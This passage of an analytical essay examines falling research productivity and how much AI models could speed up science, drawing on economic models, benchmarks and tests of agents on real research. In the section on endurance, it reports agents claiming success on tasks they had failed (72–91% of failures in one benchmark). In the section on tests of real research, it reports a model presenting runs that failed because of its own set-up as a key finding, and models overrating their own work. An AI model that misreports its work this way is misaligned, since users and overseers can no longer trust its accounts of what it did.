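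They also show why earlier studies could have gone wrong. Patents per dollar did fall among companies listed on the stock market, which researchers often study because their data are public. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 to 12 per cent, so a study that covers only manufacturers now misses most of those patents.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, however. American courts strengthened patent rights in the 1980s and later accepted many software patents, so companies had more reason to file and could patent more kinds of inventions. Fort and colleagues allow for changes that affect all companies alike, and a flood of trivial patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth. These are good answers for companies as a whole, but they don't explain why nine times the research effort produced far fewer than nine times as many new drugs,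 a shortfall measured by counting drugs rather than by economic growth.

### Crowded fields and the dispute over disruption

Citations are another way to measure progress. Chu and Evans, in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that large fields tend to keep citing the same well-known work. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 per cent. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely ever to join it.

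Chu and Evans think that readers faced with a flood of new papers have no time to weigh unfamiliar ideas, so they fall back on papers that everyone knows. Reviewers do the same, which pushes authors to relate their work to those papers. Citations measure attention, though, and a field could make good progress while everyone went on citing the same standard methods. Jones describes a different kind of overload, in which inventors struggle to learn what is already established.

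A more famous study is *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), by Park, Leahey and Funk. They used an index of whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on or along with it:

CD = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

A paper's disruption score depends on whether later papers cite it, its references, or both. The score is close to 1 if the paper makes earlier work obsolete, so that later papers cite it but not its references. It is close to −1 if the paper consolidates earlier work, so that later papers cite both. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980. The average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed about the same.

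Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that most of this decline came from missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing them, so *j* and *k* are both zero and the paper scores 1 if it has been cited at least once. Such entries were common for older papers and became rarer as record-keeping improved. Suppose they make up 10 per cent of papers in one year and 1 per cent in a later year, and all other papers score zero. The average drops from 0.1 to 0.01, a 90 per cent decline, even though science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues checked some of the original documents and found that most did have references. A plotting error had kept these entries out of the charts that would have revealed them.

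Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even without these faulty records. They may be right that there was a decline, but the size of the original estimate depended heavily on those records, so the study is now poor evidence for a collapse in originality.

### What abundant thinking would do under each explanation

If the main problem is how much one person can know, machines could help a great deal. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may overcome the limits that narrow expertise puts on human creativity. The gains should be largest in deep, fragmented fields where discoveries now need big teams. Some gains should come without new experiments, where two published findings together answer a question but nobody has read both. Jones points to GNoME, an AI system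 that predicts new materials, as an early sign. But GNoME is a specialised system that searches one kind of possibility very quickly, so it is better evidence for the value of search than of combining wide-ranging knowledge.

If the easy discoveries are gone, more thinking still helps, but each further discovery takes more research effort than the last. How long the help lasts depends on how steeply the required effort rises. Bloom and colleagues measure this with β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1 per cent of progress. They estimate it at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. If research effort jumped tenfold and then stayed level, progress would at first be ten times faster, and it would return to its old pace once the thing being improved had grown by a factor of 10^(1/β). That factor is 100,000 for chips but only about 2 for the economy, where productivity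 would double in about 18 years instead of the 45 it would take at the historical growth rate of 1.5 per cent. A tenfold increase in thinking alone would achieve less, because the research effort in these figures also includes laboratories and equipment. The question of how fast returns diminish also arises for research on AI itself.

Science need not run out of easy ideas. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat research largely as a search through combinations of existing knowledge, and the number of combinations grows faster than the knowledge does. A thousand ideas form about half a million pairs, and two thousand form about two million. Most pairs are worthless, but people can't check them all, so a field may look exhausted when it is only too large for its researchers to search. In that case, the shortage of easy ideas and the overload on researchers are partly the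 same problem, and abundant machine cognition would relieve both.

The third explanation gives the least reason for optimism. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares science to a car that burns more fuel without going any faster. The car may be climbing a hill or have a failing engine. In science, a failing engine would mean that institutions are wasting the extra money, or that good ideas face growing barriers on the way to becoming products. Bloom and colleagues also mention that companies may be doing more research just to protect their market position, and that governments may be funding too little basic research. If careers depend on the number of papers and companies file patents to block rivals, cheap cognitive labour would produce more papers and patents but little more knowledge. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan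 argue that AI could even slow science down. But a machine has no career to protect, so a laboratory whose funders cared only about results might avoid much of the problem.

Some of the evidence helps distinguish these explanations. University career rules can't account for the chip figures, because chip companies had a clear target and a strong commercial reason to hit it. They also can't account for the growth in team size that Jones found, since it appeared in companies, governments and other institutions, in the United States and abroad. Narrower expertise explains why inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields, which a shortage of easy discoveries does not.

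The evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but then roughly doubled by 2014. For cancer, it rose until the mid-1980s before falling. If research only used up a fixed stock of discoveries, productivity would not show increases like these. New methods may have opened up new possibilities, although a change in how regulators approve drugs could also raise the number of new drugs. The patents that Fort and colleagues studied also suggest that some of the slowdown happens after an idea has been produced. If so, a better supply of ideas would not fix that part.

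The fall in average research productivity probably has several causes, in a mix that varies by field. The best way to separate them would be to give a mature field far more thinking while keeping its instruments, funding and rules the same. If overload were the main problem, a burst of discoveries should follow from existing data and papers. If the easy discoveries were gone, results should come faster at first and then require steadily more effort. If institutions were at fault, the field should publish far more but learn little. Historians can't find a clean example of such a test, because whenever a field gained many more thinkers, it also gained more laboratories and more people competing for the same posts.

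## What machine cognition changes: speed, copies, memory and endurance

AI models are the first thinkers a field could add by the thousand without creating posts and laboratories for them. They read far more than any person, never tire and start work fully trained. But a model's reasoning is serial, like a person's, its copies tend to make the same mistakes, and its errors build up over a long task.

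### Speed

The best-known argument that machines will think faster compares neurons with chips. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while optical signals between processors travel more than two million times faster. Because neurons are slow, the brain has to do most of its work in parallel, and it can complete only about a hundred steps in a row within a second. Bostrom calculated that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

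This argument compares single operations, but a language model needs an enormous number of them to produce one word. Like a person, the model also has to work through a single line of reasoning one step at a time. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of an English word. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can't start the hundredth before finishing the ninety-ninth. A stack of layers, often around a hundred, computes each token, and each layer needs the output of the one below.

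Moving data slows the process further. To produce each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second. The model then produces at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chips can multiply. With a hundred layers per token, it performs at most 5,000 sequential steps a second, about 50 times Bostrom's figure for the brain. The comparison is loose because a layer and a neuron do very different things, but the result is far below ten million.

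Engineers can get around this by dividing the weights among many chips, which helps until the chips spend more time exchanging results than calculating. They can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. This works because a model can process existing text in parallel, which is also why it can read a 6,000-word paper in seconds instead of 25 minutes.

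Current models are far faster than people, but difficult work still takes them a while. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) collects measurements of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. The model took more than four minutes to produce its first token and averaged 45 minutes per benchmark task. The average task cost $26.54, and output cost $40 per million tokens. If output accounted for the whole bill, the model wrote about 660,000 tokens per task, or 250 a second. That upper limit is roughly 11,000 words a minute, about 90 times as fast as an expert typist.

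*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30 per cent faster than the previous version, and that users can choose a mode that is 2.5 times faster and costs twice as much. A model can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes simulations in which the model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of ordinary computer work, compared with about 75 for an earlier model. It also scored higher (72.6 per cent against 65.7).

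### Copies

Copying is a bigger departure from human science than speed. Jones's burden of knowledge hardly applies to a model, because its knowledge is stored in a file. Developers train it once and can then start another copy in minutes. Running many copies also uses the chips more efficiently than running one fast copy, because a single fetch of the weights can serve many conversations at once. Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

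Copies can divide a project among themselves, or they can all try the same problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.4 per cent chance in a hundred.

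The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success. But a 5 per cent success rate across many problems could also mean that the model solves a tenth of them half the time and the rest never.

| Attempts | Solved if every problem has a 5% chance | Solved if a tenth have a 50% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
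| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

If problems vary at all in difficulty, the result is lower than the simple formula gives. One model's attempts differ only through small random choices of tokens, so if its training left out an idea that the problem needs, the hundredth attempt will probably lack it too.

Real results fall between the two columns. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran a coding model on a set of real software problems. The model solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts each, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. That is a large gain, but if the problems had all been equally hard, about 30 attempts each would have solved 99 per cent.

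Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If three wrong answers were equally likely, they would match by chance a third of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. DeBardeleben suggests giving the same problem to several models that start from different assumptions, but warns that their agreement can't show an idea is sound if they share training data and fail in the same ways.

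Repeated attempts are also useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are right, and a checker accepts all 5 along with a tenth of the wrong ones. Only a third of the roughly 14 answers it accepts are right. Formal proof checkers solve this problem in mathematics, which is one reason teams of as many as 10,000 agents have been useful there. But a biologist with 14 plausible hypotheses still has to run experiments to find out which are right. A hundred attempts at $26.54 each also cost more than $2,600.

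### Duplicated effort and coordination

If a hundred agents each pick one of a hundred equally good ideas at random, they will cover only about 63 of them, because many will pick an idea that another agent has also picked. A simple list of who is doing what prevents this, but it can't stop agents with the same training from proposing similar ideas.

DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues that suggests how this might limit a machine left to generate ideas. Their system built a network of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. For the first few hundred rounds, new concepts carried the network further from where it had started. After that, the system kept adding concepts, but they took the network no further out. It still found new links between distant concepts.

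The later rounds weren't necessarily wasted. If research is largely a search through combinations of existing knowledge, as Agrawal and colleagues argue, new links between distant concepts may be the valuable part. Distance from the starting point also measures how unusual an idea is, not whether it is true. Still, a system that ran ten times as long would mostly have rearranged what it already had. DeBardeleben concludes that at some point a fresh start or an experiment is worth more than another round of thinking.

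Agents that share a project also have to keep track of one another. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, which is why adding programmers to a late software project can make it later. A simple model shows the effect on elapsed time. If a job contains *W* days of work, *n* agents share it equally, and each agent adds *c* days of coordination, the job takes

*T* = *W*/*n* + *cn*

A job finishes soonest when the number of agents is *n* = √(*W*/*c*), where *W* is the days of work it would take one agent and *c* is the days of coordination each agent adds. A job with 400 days of work and one day of coordination per agent goes fastest with 20 agents, who finish in 40 days. A hundred agents would take 104 days. If the agents worked ten times as fast but coordinated no faster, the best team would shrink to about six, and the job would still take about 13 days.

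*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for teams of people who direct AI agents. In its model, the best team size shrinks as the agents improve, and the time a job takes grows at best with the square root of the job's size. Agents could coordinate with less effort than people, since one can instantly give another its complete notes. But the recipient still has to process those notes and work out what matters, and two agents can still make incompatible assumptions.

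According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI's measurements show that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. That is about 25 hours of agent labour, or slightly more than one agent running around the clock for each person at work. OpenAI also reported faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter.

These figures show that agents already put in more hours than people in at least one research organisation, but not that its research moved four times as fast. OpenAI calls the figures preliminary, and extra computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments. An hour of an agent's time may also be worth much more or less than an hour of a researcher's, depending on the task and how much of the output gets thrown away.

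### Memory

Models are trained on more text than any person could read. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At an average reading speed, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 270,000 years to read that much. Training on this scale seems to provide the knowledge of every field's literature that a science full of narrow specialists lacks.

However, models don't store their training text in a form they can look up. Training adjusts the weights slightly with each passage, leaving a blend that is more reliable for facts that came up often. Berglund and colleagues showed one consequence in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models of the time on invented facts, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece. The models could then name the piece when given the person, but did no better than chance at naming the composer when given the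 piece. They could usually answer such questions when the prompt included the original statement. So a model trained on two papers may still miss the connection between them, and is more likely to find it if both are in its prompt.

The text in front of a model is its equivalent of working memory, and it can hold far more than the roughly four items a person can keep in mind. For most models in one of its tests, Epoch AI lets this text grow to 250,000 tokens, enough for about 30 papers of 6,000 words, before software replaces it with a summary. But a model with 30 papers available may still miss a sentence in one that contradicts a table in another. A long project can also generate far more than 250,000 tokens of code, results and notes. The agent then has to rely on summaries, which may leave out details that seemed unimportant when it wrote them but matter later.

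Most agents also don't learn from their work the way people do. A scientist who spends six years on a project finishes with better judgement. An agent can take notes, but as Liang points out, its weights stay the same throughout the task. The next copy starts with the same abilities and whatever notes it receives. Liang considers learning on the job the most likely way for machines to escape the limits in the model.

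Epoch AI has tried to measure this kind of learning with a test in which each model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. The first eight games are practice, and the better score from the last two counts. At launch, Epoch found that models didn't improve with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched top players. They may now be learning from the practice games, or they may just play better from the first game.

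### Endurance

A model reads its thousandth paper of the day as carefully as its first. Hard thinking doesn't wear out its hardware in the way it seems to tire people. An agent can also work 24 hours a day, so even at human speed it would do three eight-hour days of work in that time.

Accumulated errors limit an agent on long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing *E* steps is *p*^*E*. At 99 per cent per step, an agent completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time.

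| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps until the chance drops to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | Practically none | 4 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 2,231 |

The last column shows how often someone would have to check the work to keep each stretch at least 80 per cent reliable. According to Liang, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability takes about as much engineering as going from 90 to 99. By the formula, each such improvement cuts the number of checks tenfold, so if the engineering effort stays level, checks become less frequent quickly, not slowly as Liang argues. Liang is right that for any fixed reliability, a job twice as long needs twice as many checks.

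Errors can also build up gradually, without any single step looking wrong. Liang models an agent's drift from what its user wanted as a random walk, where each step adds a small deviation in a random direction. Because some of these deviations cancel out, the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a task 100 times longer ends up about ten times further off course.

Self-checking changes the arithmetic a great deal. If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of completing the task becomes

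(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))^*E*

Catching 80 per cent of its errors raises an agent's chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 82 per cent. Catching 90 per cent raises it to 90 per cent, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors. How many errors an agent can catch depends on the work. It can see that something is wrong when a program crashes or a checker rejects a proof, but a badly chosen control group usually produces no such signal.

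Agents often fail without noticing. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests agents on office tasks across several apps. In one analysis, agents reported the job done in 72 to 91 per cent of their failures, depending on the model. These figures come from a company that sells automation software, and the models included GPT-5.4, which is several generations old. The figures also don't measure what share of all errors the agents missed, because an agent that notices an error will often fix it, so the task doesn't count as a failure. But they show that a user can't rely on an agent's own report of success.

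A second agent can check the first agent's work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test in which one agent criticised the work as a demanding client would and another revised it, with up to 24 hours of computing time per project. Agents reached professional quality on only 16 per cent of the jobs, up from 2.5 per cent eight months earlier, and better models probably explain some of that rise. A critic with the same training as the worker is also likely to miss some of the same mistakes, for the same reasons that repeated attempts are less valuable than the formula suggests.

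The best-known measure of endurance is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long people need for the task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon of the leading models had been doubling every four months. If failures accumulated at a constant rate, a model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed at a 20-hour task a quarter of the time, and would be 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about three hours.

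Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the models. Beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A task that takes a person longer evidently doesn't always give a model more chances to fail. The formula for accumulating errors is a useful warning about long tasks, but it doesn't predict how a particular model will do.

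### Tests on real research

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress continued on tasks whose results a computer can check, while models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy to detect in code and mathematics but hard to define for a choice of research question.

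Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

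*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score doesn't show what share of the job they did. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The set leaves out one basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it.

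GPT-6 Astra made a basic error of experimental method in a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A tired scientist might also accept the first plausible explanation, but Astra did so without being tired, so endurance alone does not prevent such mistakes.

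In November Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent when graded by hand, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check its own work.

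The tests are demanding. A new employee, unlike the models, could ask questions and get comments on a first draft, and Epoch's tasks reflect the standards of one small organisation. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month. But most people who wanted a model to replace a researcher would also give it a single attempt, and more attempts would help only if the model could recognise its best one.

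Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a whole project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished and so could not have been in the training data. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who had originally studied the questions then judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, but Epoch found the same pattern of competent execution and poor research judgement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI also cannot yet automate the narrower task of inventing new ways to train AI.

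Judgement takes up little of a research project's time. In the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, coming up with the idea took far less time than data analysis, which models do much better. A model that can't choose the question could therefore still save many months, as long as a person chooses it and notices when a surprising result comes only from a fault in the set-up.

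## How much faster thinking can speed up the whole of research

How much AI speeds up research as a whole depends on how heavily the tasks it does well rely on the tasks it still does badly. Amdahl's law covers the simplest case, in which one part of a job gets faster and the rest does not. Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, extends the idea to many tasks and a limited budget. The results of his model depend on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and complementarity, the degree to which plenty of one input cannot make up for a lack of another.

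### Research as many tasks

Jones describes research on any outcome, such as survival from a cancer or the efficiency of a solar cell, with one equation:

*Ż* = *ζ* × *Z*^*φ* × [∫₀¹ *r*(*j*)^*θ* d*j*]^(1/*θ*)

*Z* is the outcome, and *Ż* is how fast it improves. Each research task has a position *j* on a line from 0 to 1, and *r*(*j*) is how much of that task gets done. *φ* is positive if past progress makes further progress easier and negative if past progress makes it harder. *ζ* is a constant that converts research into progress.

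The bracket is an average over all the tasks, and *θ* determines which kind of average. Suppose there are only two tasks, both done at a level of 1, and one improves to 100. The ordinary average (*θ* = 1) rises to 50.5. The geometric mean (*θ* = 0) rises to 10. The harmonic mean (*θ* = −1) rises to 1.98, and would never pass 2 however much that task improved. As *θ* falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the lower of the two levels, which is still 1. Jones assumes that *θ* is negative, so weak tasks limit the gains from strong ones.

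People can do every task in the model, and machines can do a share *γ* of them. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A task done by machines yields *m*(*j*) × *x*(*j*), where *x* is the quantity of machines and *m* is how productive they are. A task done by people yields *H* × *l*(*j*), where *l* is the quantity of labour and *H* is how productive people are. A laboratory gives a task to machines only if they do more of it per dollar than people do. A program that works half as fast as a researcher is therefore worth using if it costs less than half as much. The laboratory then divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make *Ż* as large as possible.

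### Perfect machines with limited jobs

Suppose that machines become *λ* times better at the tasks they already do, and that they account for a share *s* of research spending. With *θ* = −1, progress speeds up by

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/√*λ*)²

In official statistics for the United States and other rich countries, labour makes up about two thirds of research spending, so Jones often sets *s* at one third. If machines became infinitely good, so that every machine task was instant, perfect and free, the term *s*/√*λ* would vanish and research would go 1 / (2/3)², or 2.25, times as fast.

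This 2.25 is 1.5 multiplied by 1.5. The first factor is Amdahl's limit for a job in which a third of the work disappears. The second arises because a laboratory that used to spend a third of its budget on machines can now spend all of it on people, which buys 50% more labour. But extra people help only if they can divide the remaining work among themselves. If everyone is waiting for cells to grow, the second factor disappears and the speed-up is 1.5. Jones measures progress per dollar, so the square root of each of his limits is a better guide to elapsed time on a chain of serial steps.

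Even 2.25 is a high estimate, because much of the money not spent on labour goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, infinite ability removes a sixth of the cost instead of a third. The speed-up is then 1 / (5/6)², or 1.44.

Returns also diminish quickly in the model. At first, making machines 1 per cent better speeds up progress by a third of a per cent, because machines account for a third of spending. Once they are 100 times better, research goes about twice as fast, but machines account for less than 5 per cent of spending, so another 1 per cent improvement adds only about a twentieth of a per cent.

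Jones (2026) put it more bluntly in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco: "Bottlenecks kill infinities."

### Why the last few human tasks matter so much

Machines can also take over tasks that people do now. Jones's main example assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks for a third of the money. If people keep a share *ρ* of their present tasks, the speed-up with *θ* = −1 is

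1 / [*ρ*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *ρ*(1 − *γ*)) / (*γ*√*λ*)]²

The first term in the brackets is the cost of the tasks people still do, and the second is the cost of the tasks machines do.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
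| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Improving the machines or giving them more tasks does little by itself. Infinitely good machines that take over no new tasks speed up research 2.25 times, and so do machines that take over every task at their present ability. Doing both can speed up research far more. Infinitely good machines speed it up at most 4 times if they take over a quarter of the human tasks, and at most 225 times if they take over 90 per cent.

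Automating another 5 per cent of human tasks matters much more when people have few tasks left. Going from none to 5 per cent raises the limit from 2.25 to about 2.5, while going from 90 to 95 per cent raises it from 225 to 900. Once machine tasks cost nothing, the whole budget goes on the tasks that people still do. Halving the number of those tasks halves the work holding up the project and doubles the money for each remaining task, so progress is four times as fast.

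The limit of 225 assumes that every research machine becomes infinitely productive, including telescopes, particle accelerators and the buildings that house them. Jones notes that his larger multiples are harder to reach if AI does only some of the machine tasks. If half of the spending on machines goes to ones that AI can't improve, as in the 1.44 case, the limit with 90 per cent of human tasks automated drops from 225 to about 18. Automating the last tenth would only double it, to 36, because those machines would then be the bottleneck.

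Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold, roughly what the industrial revolution did for economic growth. With *θ* = −1, AI has to take over about half of human research tasks to do this, however intelligent it is. If half of the spending on machines stays as it is, the share rises to about 78 per cent.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The larger limits are extremely sensitive to *θ*.

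| Infinitely good machines do | *θ* = −½ | *θ* = −1 | *θ* = −2 | *θ* → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All present machine tasks | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 58 | 15 |

If machines do only the tasks they do now, the speed-up is modest for every value of *θ* in the table. If they take over nearly all tasks, it could be 15-fold or more than 3,000-fold, depending on *θ*. Anyone who expects AI to do most of research therefore needs a good estimate of *θ* to predict the speed-up, but nobody has one.

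Jones relies mainly on a study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They compared citations to a team's papers or patents with its members' individual citation records. In hundreds of fields, weaker members lowered the team's result more than stronger members raised it, and the typical team's result was close to the harmonic mean of its members' records, with *θ* at about −1.

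This is evidence of complementarity between researchers, but it bears only indirectly on the question about machines. The study varied people, not equipment or software. Two co-authors may also be able to do some of each other's work, which a chemist and a centrifuge can't, and this would make bottlenecks between tasks stronger than those between people. The data contain no researcher who is a million times better than the others. The equation assumes that *θ* stays the same at that extreme, which nobody has tested.

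Jones also cites historical evidence. Inverting the matrix for a large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. Microscopes and telescopes greatly extended human sight, but biology and astronomy still advance at a human pace. Over five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled.

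These examples show that even an enormous improvement in one task can leave the overall pace of research much the same. They are less useful for estimating *θ*, because the problems may also have been getting harder. If economics would have slowed down without computers, computers did more than its steady pace suggests. Steady progress despite such improvements could result from either strong bottlenecks or a shortage of easy discoveries, which have different consequences for AI. Jones admits that it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics.

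Jones suggests an experiment that could separate the two. Researchers would define a research goal, list its tasks, and vary how much help teams get with each one. If excellent help with half the tasks barely improved the result, *θ* would be strongly negative. Existing AI benchmarks are poorly suited to this because most report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is an ordinary average. A high average can still mean failure in practice, since a rocket with 2 per cent of its parts wrong may explode. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which models try to replicate machine-learning papers, is closer to what Jones proposes. It breaks 20 papers down into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately, so it could show both which tasks machines do well and how much the others matter.

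### Why a first burst may fade

The figures so far describe the immediate effect of better machines. The later effect depends on *φ*. If *φ* is negative, each advance makes the next one slower in absolute terms. For outcomes measured by percentage growth, such as national income, the burst fades whenever *φ* is below 1, because the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

In Jones's equation, *φ* equals 1 − β, where β is Bloom and colleagues' measure of how steeply research gets harder. The 2020 published version of their paper estimates β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the US economy, slightly below the working paper's 3.4, so *φ* is about 0.8 for chips and −2.1 for the economy. If AI makes research across the economy four times as productive in a single step and nothing else changes, growth returns to its old pace after about 16 years. By then productivity has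 risen by a little more than half, which would usually take about 30 years. If research instead becomes 225 times as productive, growth returns to its old pace after about 21 years, but by then productivity has risen 5.7-fold, which would take more than a century at the historical rate. Even a temporary speed-up can therefore raise productivity a lot, and it would last longer if the machines kept improving.

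Small speed-ups would matter too if they lasted. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, about the effect of a 1.44-fold speed-up, would make people 50 times richer in 150 years. At 1.8 per cent they would be about 15 times richer. Based on the estimate for the US economy, however, a single improvement in AI could not sustain the higher rate for nearly that long.

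Speeding up economic growth is also harder than speeding up one field. People need food, housing, transport and medical care, and having plenty of one does little to make up for a lack of another. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back a field, and slow fields then hold back the economy. The same applies to lifespan, since people cured of cancer would die of heart disease or dementia a few years later.

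### Amodei's five limiting factors

Jones took his central question from Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, a former biologist, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He proposed talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists talk about the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He argued that we should similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a task, and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

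He had in mind a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He listed five things that would still limit them.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the last. The second limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better without a bigger accelerator.

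The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so much better measurements extend forecasts only slightly. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days. The fourth is human constraints, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is physical law, which sets limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computation needs.

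Most of these fit Jones's model as tasks that AI can't do or can't speed up. Intrinsic complexity does not, because the model assumes that doing more of every task always produces more progress. If nobody can predict a system far ahead, automating all the research on it won't help much.

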